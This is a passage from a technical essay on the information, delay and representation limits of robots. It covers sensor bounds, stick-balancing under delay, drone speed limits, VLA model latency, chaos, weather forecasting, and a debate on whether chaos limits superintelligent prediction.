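A proof of this kind works only if an actual policy with the better sensor beats the ceiling for the worse one, so it often fails when the two sensors are nearly equal. No calculation is needed if one sensor is a noisier copy of the other. Yoon and Kim (2026) proved in *Finite Reliability Representations* that adding independent noise to a sensor never makes two possible situations easier to tell apart from the next reading. A robot with the cleaner sensor could also add the noise itself. But most pairs of sensors, such as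 a camera and a depth sensor, are not related in this way, and which is better can depend on the task.

### Correcting for the effect of feedback

The backward calculation assumes that the robot has ignored its sensor up to the step under study. It therefore overestimates how much information a good policy can receive, as with the well-balanced pole described earlier, and the excess can build up over many steps.

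Pacelli and Theodorou derived a bound that corrects for this. Their result is a floor under the cost of any policy, and the cost may be arbitrarily large. For any positive number β,

lowest possible cost ≥ F_β − (I ln 2)/β

where I is the total information in all the readings, in bits, and F_β is the smallest value, over all fixed sequences of actions, of −(1/β) ln E[exp(−β × cost)]. This quantity, called a free energy, is a kind of average cost that gives extra weight to lucky runs. When β is close to zero it is the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the cost of the luckiest run. A robot with a sensor can do better than an open-loop policy because it can choose actions that suit the circumstances, as if it were luckier, and the term with I limits how much better.

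In the ball example, assign each miss a loss of 1. The best β is about 2.09, which gives an F_β of 0.276 and an information term of 0.166. The robot must therefore miss at least 11% of the balls, the same answer as before.

The correction comes from choosing I to be consistent with the controller's average cost, J. A low J means that the state stays near its target, and by Shannon's formula a narrow spread of states limits how much information each reading can provide. That limit implies a minimum cost, and if the minimum is above J, no controller can achieve J. Lowering J reduces the available information and raises the minimum, so J and the minimum are equal at exactly one value, and no controller can have a lower average cost. A computer can find this value, called a fixed point, by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The earlier calculation for a drifting particle balanced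 information against spread in the same way.

Pacelli and Theodorou tested the bound on a one-variable linear system whose lowest possible cost is known. The variable shrinks by 5% at each step and receives random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cost is the sum of the squared errors and squared corrections. The bound was over half of the lowest possible cost when the sensor noise had a standard deviation of about 2, and over 80% of it when the noise's standard deviation was about 10.

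The paper's abstract describes the 80% result as applying at moderate sensor noise, but this noise is large compared with the system's own variation, which has a standard deviation of only about 0.32 without control. The bound is tightest when the sensor barely improves control. With a noise level of 10, the best controller's long-run control cost is only about 1% lower than that of a controller that ignores its sensor. The reduction is about 15% with a noise level of 2 and would be about 85% with a perfect sensor.

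The second test simulated a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that moves at constant speed, steering around a figure of eight. Its sensor measured position but not heading, and random errors disturbed the steering. When the sensor noise was 0.1 metres, the new lower bound was about 10% of a standard controller's cost, which leaves a wide gap between the two. The version that used the uncontrolled system's information gave a negative bound, which is useless because costs cannot be negative. The new bound was informative at every noise level tested.

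### How often robots need to look

The reverse question is how much information a robot can do without. In *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025) studied this by hiding sensor readings from trained policies part of the time. The policies plan several actions ahead, so they could continue with the current plan until the next sensor reading.

Across seven simulated tasks, most policies did about as well when they looked once every five steps as when they looked at every step. In three of the tasks, one look at the start was nearly enough. The robot arm in these tasks fitted a nut over a peg, put a pod into a coffee machine or threaded a needle.

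These simulations contained no randomness, and the sensor gave the complete state without error. An ideal policy could therefore calculate every later state from the first reading, and later readings would give it no new information. Real policies model the dynamics imperfectly, so some lost performance when they read the sensor less often. Larger and better-trained policies lost less. Krishna and colleagues also built a small grid world in which the robot's moves sometimes went wrong at random, and there even an ideal policy had to keep reading the sensor.

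The robot also needed more information at some times than at others. In one run of a task of swinging a ball into a cup, the reading at step 20 was critical, because by then the ball was certain to fall in and the robot needed no further readings. A sensor's average rate in bits per second does not show whether it will deliver the right information at such a moment.

A policy can also do well with few looks because it would use more readings badly. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) considers policies that learn by copying human demonstrations, which often contain pauses. According to the paper, a policy with a short memory cannot tell how long it has already paused, so it may wait far too long and run out of time if it makes a fresh decision at every step. Committing to a long sequence of actions prevents this, so looking less often can improve the score even when the readings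 are useful.

### What stands in the way for a car or a humanoid

A proved limit on how well a car can drive with only cameras would help settle the argument about whether driverless cars need lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Calculating that limit requires a model of the camera that gives the probability of every possible image in every situation. A short formula was enough for the simulated depth sensor, but a street camera's images also depend on clothing, weather, reflections and much else.

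Engineers can avoid part of this problem by estimating information from real images. In *Information-driven design of imaging systems*, Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues (2024) estimated the entropy of a set of images by fitting a probability model to them, then subtracted the entropy due to noise. A poor fit makes the estimate too high, so an upper bound on performance calculated from it is looser but still valid if the noise estimate is right.

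A camera usually captures far more information than a task needs. When Pinkard and colleagues tested cameras on recognising ten kinds of object, the images contained about 100 times the 3.3 bits needed to name the object, and the total information did not predict which design would do best. In the one-step formula, the ceiling reaches 100% when I reaches log₂(1/q). If the best open-loop policy succeeded once in a million attempts, 20 bits would be enough to make the ceiling useless. For a single decision, the ceiling remains valid if we count only information about what affects the reward, such as the positions of pedestrians, but calculating that amount again requires a model of how pedestrians appear in images.

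Long tasks are also a problem because the backward calculation has to cover every sequence of actions. The robot that followed the falling ball had nine possible speeds, so 6,561 sequences led to its fifth and last step. More than 10⁹⁴ would lead to a hundredth step, which a car that makes ten decisions a second reaches in ten seconds. The calculation also has to find the best action at each step, which the researchers did by trying every one. That is impossible for a steering wheel, which can take any angle within its range, and a ceiling calculated for a few preset angles does not apply to a policy that uses others.

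The free-energy bound allows continuous actions, and Pacelli and Theodorou computed it for runs of 100 steps. But it assumes Gaussian sensor noise, and for nonlinear sensors its limit on information grows with the number of pixels. The condition that guarantees a correct numerical answer also requires smooth dynamics, and a humanoid's motion changes abruptly each time a foot hits the ground. Even for the Dubins car, Pacelli and Theodorou checked this condition only approximately, using random samples.

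Another general method, information relaxation, lets an imaginary policy see all future random events. For the ball, this gives a ceiling of 100%, which is valid but uninformative. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) describes how to lower such ceilings by penalizing the policy for using knowledge of the future. This requires a well-chosen penalty, which depends on estimates of how good each action is.

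For a few tasks, geometry is enough to work out how little sensing a robot needs. *LEMCA* (Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman, 2026) describes a result by the roboticist Erdmann about a robot that must reach a disk on a flat surface, although each move can err by up to a fixed fraction of its length. The robot needs to know only which of three equal sectors around the disk it is in, which takes at most 1.6 bits per reading. Most tasks cannot be analyzed this neatly, so the paper uses a language model to propose sensor arrangements and tests them in simulation. For navigation among obstacles, the best designs increased sensing and planning only when obstacles were near, and used about a tenth of the resources of designs with fixed settings.

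Car designers can also compare sensors by measuring how existing software performs with them. In *CODEI*, Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025) measured how often object-detection programs missed objects or reported ones that were not there. They used 205 simulated city-driving scenarios to work out what a car must detect, then searched for the sensors that could do this with the fewest resources. Cameras were the better choice for a cheap, light design, and lidar for saving energy and computing. This result applies only to the programs compared, unlike a proved ceiling, and a better program for camera images could change it.

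## What does delay cost a robot?

Most of the limits so far assume that a robot can act on each reading at once. But a camera needs time to form an image, a computer to process it and a motor to respond, so the robot always acts on slightly old information. A more accurate sensor does not remove this delay. Suppose a robot measures a pole's lean perfectly but responds 0.2 seconds late. If it has a model of the pole's physics and a record of its own recent pushes, it can calculate where the pole should be now. That calculation leaves out any gust that struck during those 0.2 seconds, and because the pole is unstable, the gust's effect grows until the robot responds.

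### How delay amplifies errors

In the 1940s the American engineer Hendrik Bode found that feedback can only reduce disturbances at some frequencies by making them worse at others. Let S(f) be the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance that oscillates f times a second. If S is 0.1, feedback removes 90% of the effect, and if S is 2, feedback doubles it. Bode's sensitivity integral, written in bits, is

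∫₀^∞ log₂ S(f) df = R_exp/2

where R_exp is the expansion rate in bits per second. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm. In a system that is stable by itself, the right side is zero and the two must balance. In an unstable system, the harm has to outweigh the help. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. The formula holds for linear feedback whose strength falls off fast enough at high frequencies.

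For a 1-metre pole the right side is about 2.3. If a controller cuts all disturbances below 1 hertz to an eighth, that band contributes −3, so the other frequencies must contribute 5.3. Disturbances at those frequencies grow by less than 1% if this contribution is spread evenly over 500 hertz, but more than double if it is confined to 5 hertz. A robot that responds late has to confine it to a narrow band, because at high frequencies its corrections arrive out of step with the errors and it must keep its feedback weak.

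Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, derive a simple bound on how well anyone can balance a stick despite delay. Let T(f) be the factor by which noise in the readings, at frequency f, moves the top of the pole. Then

largest value of T(f) ≥ e^(pτ)

where p is the pole's growth rate per second and τ is the total delay from measurement to action.

The proof uses a signal that grows at the same rate as the pole. The pole's response to such a signal has no limit, so T must equal 1 for any controller that keeps the pole up. But the controller works with a reading from τ seconds ago, when the signal was smaller by a factor of e^(pτ), so the rest of the loop has to multiply the reading by the same factor to compensate. A theorem about stable systems then guarantees that the loop amplifies some steady oscillation by at least that factor.

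| Delay | Smallest possible peak, 1 m pole | Smallest possible peak, 10 cm pole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 s | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 s | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 s | 2.6 | 20 |
| 0.5 s | 4.8 | 140 |

With the 10-centimetre pole and a delay of 0.2 seconds, 1 millimetre of noise at the worst frequency moves the top of the pole by at least 7.2 millimetres. The pole lengths assume a weight on a light rod. A uniform stick behaves like a weight at two-thirds of its length, so the columns also describe sticks of 1.5 metres and 15 centimetres. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for a person and consider 0.2 seconds unrealistically fast, which fits with people being able to balance a broom on one palm but not a pencil.

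The bound holds for any controller in the linear model. It still allows balancing, since a robot with very little noise can tolerate a large amplification, but a real cart can move only as far as its track allows.

The bound also depends on which point of the pole the robot watches. A pole can swing so that a point partway up stays still, and a camera fixed on that point misses the motion. For a 1-metre pole watched at its middle, this multiplies the bound by another 5.8. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, used this effect to test whether learned controllers degrade as the theory predicts. They hid the top of a simulated 1-metre pole, without varying the delay, and trained policies to balance it for ten seconds using the highest visible point.

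With exact readings of that point, policies trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time when at least 80% of the pole was visible. With a depth camera, the success rate at 80% visibility fell to 69%. With a colour camera, whose errors were about eight times as large, the success rate was 58% when the whole pole was visible, 1% at 90% visibility and zero at 80%. Noise therefore reduced the success rate more when less of the pole was visible, as the theory predicts.

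At 70% visibility, however, even the policies with exact readings failed every time. The bound does not imply these failures, because there was no noise to amplify. Xu, Lee and colleagues suspect that in the harder versions only nearly optimal policies earn enough reward to learn from, so a better training method might have avoided some of the failures.

### A speed limit for drones

Delay also limits robots that are in no danger of falling over. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2019) calculates how fast a drone can fly among obstacles it has not seen before. It assumes that the obstacles are stationary, the drone's forward speed is constant and its acceleration is limited.

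A drone flying at speed v first detects an obstacle at range R, so it has R/v seconds before it arrives. It uses up τ seconds reacting. It must then move sideways by a distance w, large enough to clear the obstacle, and if it accelerates at a for half the distance and brakes for the other half, this takes 2√(w/a) seconds. The highest safe speed is therefore

v_max = R/(τ + 2√(w/a))

The drones of the time used cameras with delays of 26 milliseconds for a single camera, 17 for a stereo pair and 7 for an event camera, a sensor whose pixels each report changes in brightness as they happen. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) put these delays into the formula for a drone that detects obstacles at 2 metres, must move 0.8 metres sideways and can accelerate at 10 m/s². The drone's speed limits are 3.38, 3.43 and 3.49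 metres per second, respectively. With no delay, the limit would be only 3.54. The sideways move takes 0.57 seconds, which is most of the available time with any of these cameras.

Doubling the detection range doubles the safe speed. Reducing the delay helps more as the drone becomes more agile. For a drone that can accelerate at 200 m/s², about 20 times gravity, replacing the single camera with the event camera would raise the limit by 14%, from 13.1 to 15.0 metres per second. The formula doesn't limit the speed of every policy, since a drone may slow down or pass the obstacle while still moving sideways.

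Mandaokar and Rinner also built a drone that uses radar to avoid thrown balls. Processing each radar frame took about 14 milliseconds. The tracking software then took a median of 61 milliseconds to classify the ball as a threat, and the evasive move took 0.33 seconds. The drone avoided the ball in all 59 flight tests, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 metres per second. They conclude that detection range, the accuracy of the ball's estimated velocity and the drone's agility limit the safe speed more than sensing delay does.

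Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, compared the theory with what drones achieve. They added the time a drone needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, about 125 milliseconds, and dropped the requirement to stop the sideways motion. In a simulated test, a drone had to avoid a pole it could detect at 6 metres. The speed limit was about 13.5 metres per second for their neural network, which took 10 milliseconds to process an image, and about 12.0 metres per second for an older mapping program, which took 65 milliseconds.

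Given perfect depth readings, the network avoided the pole every time at speeds up to 7 metres per second, and 60% of the time at 10. The mapping program began to fail above 5. Its extra delay lowers its theoretical limit by only 11%, so most of its disadvantage came from poor planning. With realistic depth readings, the mapping program did even worse, because it needed two or three images to confirm that an obstacle was real, and waiting for them added to the delay.

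The same network then flew a real drone through forests with an onboard processing time of 42 milliseconds. It had no crashes at 3 and 5 m/s, and it succeeded in 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s and 60% of flights at 10 m/s. Comparable earlier systems had flown at 2.3 m/s at most. Most of the failures at 10 m/s happened near gaps less than a metre wide, where a single wrong action causes a crash.

Racing drones are faster still, exceeding 80 kilometres an hour (22 metres per second) according to the University of Zurich's *Agile Drone Flight* page. But they fly through a sequence of gates, and a drone given the next gate's position in advance does not have to wait for its camera to detect it. In a forest, geometry also limits speed, and Majumdar and colleagues cite a proof that among randomly placed obstacles there is a critical speed above which no endless collision-free path exists.

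### How long large models take

Vision-language-action models take much longer to respond than a drone's camera. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured the delay of π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The robot's controller needed a new action every 20 milliseconds, but the model took 76 milliseconds to respond on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics processor. With the scheduling method described below, the model took 97 milliseconds, and the total delay was 109 milliseconds for a robot fixed in place and 139 for a mobile one. The mobile robot's network connection, though wired, accounted for 21 milliseconds of its delay.

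Part of the delay comes from inefficient code. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculate the shortest possible time for a given model to run on a given processor, based on the number of arithmetic operations and the amount of data the processor must read from memory. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with three cameras and an RTX 4090, the minimum is 30 milliseconds, and carefully tuned code took 37. With one camera, the minimum is 15 milliseconds and the tuned code took 20. The tuned code is therefore already close to the limit for that model on that processor, and going much faster requires a smaller or simpler model, or a processor with faster memory. *TurboVLA* (2026) takes the first approach and runs at 32 calls a second on an RTX 4090, not counting the time to prepare and transfer the images.

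Computers that fit on a robot are slower. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots. Before tuning, a call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in these times. The number of steps a model has to perform one after another mattered more. The slowest model writes its actions as 208 digits and other symbols, which it computes one at a time.

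Tuning made GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots, 2.6 times as fast, cutting its delay from about 120 to about 45 milliseconds. Even then, the stages that process images ran at only 6–42% of the speed the hardware allows, so better software could still reduce the delay considerably. Better software could not do this for every model. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) reports a median delay of 225 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and a calculated minimum of 340 for the same model on the Jetson AGX Thor because its memory is slower.

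According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), finishing a call within one control step is practically unattainable. This is still roughly true for a robot that needs an action every 20 milliseconds. But many robots use 50-millisecond steps, and TurboVLA and the tuned version of π0 both finish a call within that time.

### Acting while the model computes

Most large models compensate for the delay with action chunking, in which the model predicts a series of actions and the robot carries out several of them before looking again. π0.5 predicts 50 actions, one second's worth, and robots typically carry out about half of them. Chunking lets a slow model supply actions at a high rate. In the tests by Xu, Tan and colleagues, 10 of 19 model configurations on the Jetson produced actions fast enough for a robot that uses 20 a second.

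That test measures how many actions a model supplies, and is a poor guide to how soon the robot reacts. A model that predicts 50 actions at a time could take up to 2.5 seconds per call and still pass. Between looks, the robot follows an open-loop policy. If π0.5 looks every half second and takes 0.12 seconds to compute, an event just after one look may not affect the robot's motion until 0.62 seconds later. In that time, an error in balancing a 1-metre pole would grow about sevenfold.

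Simple chunking also causes trouble where one chunk ends and the next begins. If the robot stops to wait for the model, its movements become slow and halting. If it keeps moving, the new chunk may not fit the old one. For instance, the old chunk might take the arm above an obstacle and the new one below it, and a sudden switch between them would jerk the arm.

Real-time chunking, introduced by Black and colleagues, makes the new chunk consistent with the old one. The robot starts computing the new chunk while it's still carrying out the old one. If the computation takes six control steps, the new chunk's first six actions are already in the past when it's ready. The method fixes those six at the old chunk's values, and the model fills in the rest to match. It also pulls the following actions towards the old plan, with a pull that weakens to zero for later actions. The method works with models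 that produce actions by gradually refining random noise, and it needs no retraining.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking in 480 trials of six tasks for a two-armed robot, including folding shirts, plugging in a cable and lighting a candle with a match. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not measurably slow the robot when it used real-time chunking. When it paused between chunks instead, it became steadily slower as the delay increased. Averaging overlapping chunks, an older remedy, made the robot shake so badly at these delays that it triggered the protective stop.

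Smooth motion does not make a robot react sooner, because the six fixed actions cannot respond to anything new and the correction added 21 milliseconds to each call. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes an alternative, training models to continue from the previous chunk instead of correcting their output while the robot runs. In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks with random errors in the robot's movements, real-time chunking's performance improved as the robot looked more often. The real robot could look so rarely because shirts and cables mostly stay where they are.

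A robot can also save time by following the planned path faster than the model specified, as in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026). At double speed, it goes twice as far along its plan while waiting for the next one, so the information it acts on is older relative to its progress. The paper therefore scores robots by successes per 1,000 control steps, including waiting time, because moving faster doesn't help if it causes too many failures.

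Two-speed designs shorten the reaction time itself. A large model interprets the scene and the instruction a few times a second, while a small network uses the large model's latest output to choose actions more often. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) uses one model in two modes on a computer suited to drones. It chooses an action in 51 milliseconds and describes the scene in 150 to 165, so describing the scene at every step would cut the rate from about 20 actions a second to 6 or 7. As Black and colleagues point out, a two-speed design limits the size of the fast network and needs its own training method. The fast network may also be using an outdated interpretation of the scene.

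The human body has a similar arrangement, and Leong and Doyle suggest a way to notice it. If you shake your hand in front of your face, it looks blurred, because your eyes follow it using slow visual processing. If you keep your hand still and shake your head just as fast, the hand looks sharper, because a quick reflex steadies your eyes without waiting for vision.

### Where delay binds today

Delay rarely limits a robot that only has to stay upright or hold a course, because a separate fast controller handles this. In Loquercio and colleagues' drone, the neural network chose a path about 24 times a second, a second program sent 100 commands a second to follow it, and a third corrected the drone's rotation 2,000 times a second. Even with a 5-millisecond delay, the smallest possible peak for a 10-centimetre pole is only 1.05.

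When a large model handles objects that are lying still, delay mostly slows the robot down, and real-time chunking recovers much of the lost time. Delay limits the robot much more when something moves unpredictably. A cup sliding at 1 metre per second travels 14 centimetres during the 139 milliseconds that π0.5 took on the mobile robot, and 62 centimetres in the worst case with chunking. A robot can predict the path of a thrown ball, but not what a person reaching across the table will do next.

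The effect of delay therefore depends on which computation the robot has to wait for. For the drone with a 2-metre detection range, an event camera with a 7-millisecond delay lowers the safe speed by about 1% compared with no delay. If a model that takes 225 milliseconds had to approve every evasive move, the safe speed would fall by 28%, to 2.5 metres per second.

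## How finely must a robot represent the world to predict it and act in it?

A robot that acts on old information has to predict how the world has changed since its last reading. How far ahead it can predict depends on the resolution of its sensors, memory and representations, because two situations that look identical to the robot now may be very different a second later.

### How far ahead a measurement reaches

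Suppose a robot measures a system with an initial error e₀, and the system multiplies small errors by e^(λt) over t seconds. A prediction stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance, so the prediction horizon is

t = ln(tolerance/e₀)/λ

Errors in predicting the fall of an unbalanced 1-metre pole grow at a rate λ of 3.13 per second. If the robot's initial error is 1 millimetre, counting position and speed together, and it can tolerate an error of 10 centimetres, it can predict the fall for about 1.5 seconds. Making the measurement a thousand times as precise adds only 2.2 seconds, because each extra bit of precision halves the initial error and so adds one doubling time, or 0.22 seconds. These figures assume that the lean stays small and that no gust strikes the pole.

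In a chaotic system, errors also grow exponentially at first, but the motion stays within bounds and never settles down. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023, for the research group AI Impacts) gives an example. A pinball bounces without friction among three round posts, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps L of 5 centimetres. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart hit a post at points where the angle of its surface differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart when they reach the next post. With these dimensions, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

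| Initial error | Falling 1 m pole, until the error is 10 cm | Pinball, until the error is 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.7 seconds | 0.4 bounces |
| 1 mm | 1.5 seconds | 1.9 bounces |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 3.7 seconds | 6.2 bounces |
| The width of an atom | 6.6 seconds | 11.9 bounces |

After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom in the ball's starting position has grown larger than the radius of a post. Measuring that position even more precisely would not help much, because quantum mechanics would then make the ball's speed less certain.

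### What weather forecasts show

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In more recent simulations, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

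In the atmosphere, errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms, and they spread to larger scales, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, endless improvement would add only ten days in total. Meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect.

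Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures, and they need far less computing. But small errors do not grow in these networks as the butterfly effect requires. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that coarse training data explain both the networks' success and the missing error growth. They think the networks learn how small eddies affect large weather systems on average, without having to follow each eddy and its rapidly growing errors.

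They tested this on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. The network trained on the full data forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than the one trained on only those variables, at widely spaced times. In the network trained on less detailed data, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the atmospheric model itself.

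Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a forecasting system with separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts made with 24-hour steps were useful for 9.3 days, and those made with 1-hour steps for only 2.0 days. However, the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives errors more chances to build up, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of finer data. The simplified model provides better evidence, because networks that took the shortest steps but were never given the fast variables still behaved mostly like the coarse ones.

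A finer representation can make predictions worse. A robot pushing a box across a floor may do better by learning how friction behaves on average than by trying to track every piece of grit. But a robot that has learned only averages may fail when something unusual happens. AI weather models also struggle with extremes unlike any in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether missing detail is part of the reason.

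Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They took GraphCast, another AI weather model, and adjusted its starting state until its forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. When they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days. They think the simplest explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for that long.

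Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. Starting from the same states reduced Pangu-Weather's error four days ahead by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to only 14 days of weather, errors after day 14 grew about as fast as they do early in an ordinary forecast. The experiment shows that suitable starting states exist for GraphCast, but this is only weak evidence that better measurements would let forecasters predict the weather a month ahead.

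### Does chaos limit a superintelligent machine?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. To extend a forecast by equal steps, a machine must multiply the precision of its initial measurement at each step, and heat and quantum effects keep the initial error above some minimum. They accept that a machine can often predict statistics when it can't predict individual events. For example, a forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year can still say how often it rains in that month. In some chaotic systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

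*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that limit the benefits of greater intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. Chaos is a form of intrinsic complexity, and Amodei expects even a very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers do now. He also expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time.

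Heninger also concludes that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Readers who replied to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong dispute this conclusion. According to one, expert players can keep a ball in play for days. They catch it with the flippers and send it up a chosen ramp, so they rarely need to predict a long series of bounces. Heninger describes the same technique but treats it as a sign that players have to avoid the chaotic parts of the table.

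Another reply is that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. Fusion reactors, for instance, confine chaotic plasma with controllers that are fast but not very sophisticated. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system that rapid vibration can hold upright. It also argues that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who still plan successfully. A comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a capable AI would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. AI Impacts has accepted part of this. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) says that an AI could outplay people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic areas.

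Feedback lets a robot track the falling pole with much coarser measurements. To predict the pole's position to within 10 centimetres for 10 seconds from a single measurement, the robot would need an initial error of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, which is roughly the size of an atomic nucleus and 45 bits finer than the tolerance. With feedback, it needs the same 45 bits over the 10 seconds, but it can collect them at 4.5 bits per second, the minimum rate under the data-rate theorem. If it measures ten times a second, it only has to predict 0.1 seconds ahead, and an error of 7 centimetres takes that long to grow to 10. Feedback also reveals gusts that strike after the first measurement, which a more precise first measurement could not.

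The replies are therefore right that a short prediction horizon does not by itself limit performance. It limits a robot that can act only once, or whose actions are too slow or too weak to correct the growing errors. A robot that launches a pinball among the posts and can't touch it again can still predict only about 12 bounces. Weather is a harder case because, as AI Impacts notes, anyone trying to control it would have to adjust their efforts daily as new errors grew.

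### What a small memory should keep

A robot may measure something precisely and then store only part of it. Rate-distortion theory, another branch of information theory that began with Shannon, gives the minimum number of bits needed to record something to a given accuracy. It starts with a distortion, a penalty d(x, y) for recording y when the truth is x. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between truth and record that keeps the average penalty at or below D. For a Gaussian quantity with variance σ² and a penalty equal to the squared error,

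R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

If a pole's lean varies with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, recording it with a typical error of 0.3 degrees takes at least 3.3 bits. Recording it with a typical error of 0.03 degrees takes at least 6.6 bits.

A robot's mistakes matter only if they lead to worse actions, but squared error treats all mistakes of the same size alike. The penalty can therefore be the reward that the robot loses by choosing action y in situation x. Abin, Gohari and Eckford (2026), in *Subjective Distortion*, use this penalty to derive a limit on what an agent can achieve with R bits of information per step. They imagine a helper who knows the whole future and gives the agent all its bits at the start, in whatever form is most useful. No real agent can do better with the same number of bits, so the limit holds for any policy.

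They also let the penalty depend on the previous action. In their example, a bacterium has to guess which of two sugars will come next. The penalty is 1 for a wrong guess, plus c whenever the bacterium switches on the genes for the second sugar. If the sugars arrive at random with equal frequency, a bacterium that always guesses right switches on those genes in a quarter of all steps, so its average penalty is c/4 per step. A bacterium that never switches them on is wrong half the time, so its average penalty is 0.5. When c is above 2, ignoring information about the next sugar gives a lower average penalty than following it at every step. A robot arm that needs time to change its gripper faces a similar choice.

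When past actions matter in this way, the exact minimum number of bits is generally unknown, but Abin and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds on it. In the bacterium example, their lower bound doesn't depend on the switching penalty c, so it can't show how much extra information is needed when c is high.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent whose memory has only K possible states when it makes a decision. Two histories can safely share a state if one action is good enough after either of them, even if the histories look nothing alike. Suppose a robot has seen a mug in one of 64 places around a house. Remembering the exact place takes 6 bits. But if the robot only has to choose which of four rooms to drive to, and can look for the mug when it arrives, 2 bits are enough.

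Checking histories in pairs is not enough to show that they can all share a memory state. Suppose a delivery robot can take a lift, a ramp or an outdoor path. After one history only the lift and the ramp work, after another only the ramp and the path, and after a third only the lift and the path. Any two of these histories have a working route in common, but no route works after all three, so they can't all share a memory state.

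The paper also proves a minimum memory size. Two histories conflict if every action loses more than 2ε of reward after at least one of them. If the largest set of histories that all conflict with one another contains P histories, any memory that keeps the loss to ε must carry at least log₂ P bits. Erasing those bits releases heat, but very little for a memory this small. Deciding whether K states are enough for a given loss is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

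The researchers then built a memory for language models that separates two cases only when the data show that they require different answers. They tested it on questions about long conversations. The similarity of two pieces of text correlated only weakly (0.10) with whether they belonged together as evidence. With the same memory budget, the new method recovered 83% of the relevant evidence, compared with 66% for a method based on similarity. It scored only slightly higher overall than the best rival system (0.91 compared with 0.89, each with a spread of about 0.04).

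These tests involved conversations, not robots. The theory also treats each decision as separate, whereas a robot's action changes the situations it faces next. The principle still explains some robot failures. The imitation policies described earlier had no record of how long they had already paused, a small piece of information that would have changed their next action. Storing more detail about the scene would not have helped.

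### When similar things share a representation

A robot also loses detail when its neural network represents different things in similar ways. This can help the robot apply what it learned from picking up one mug to an unfamiliar one. But it can also hinder the robot when it has to fetch one particular mug from a shelf full of them.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, derive a trade-off between these two abilities. In their generalization test, a model sees two items and a third, called the probe, and has to say which item is closer to the probe. In their identification test, the probe is identical to one of the two items, and the model has to say which. The model gives two things a similarity of 1 if they lie within a distance ε of each other and 0 if they don't, and it chooses each item with a probability proportional to its similarity to the probe. Let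 b be the average share of all possible items that lie within ε of a given one. If this share is the same everywhere, then

probability of correct generalization = ½ + b − b²

probability of correct identification = 1 − b/2

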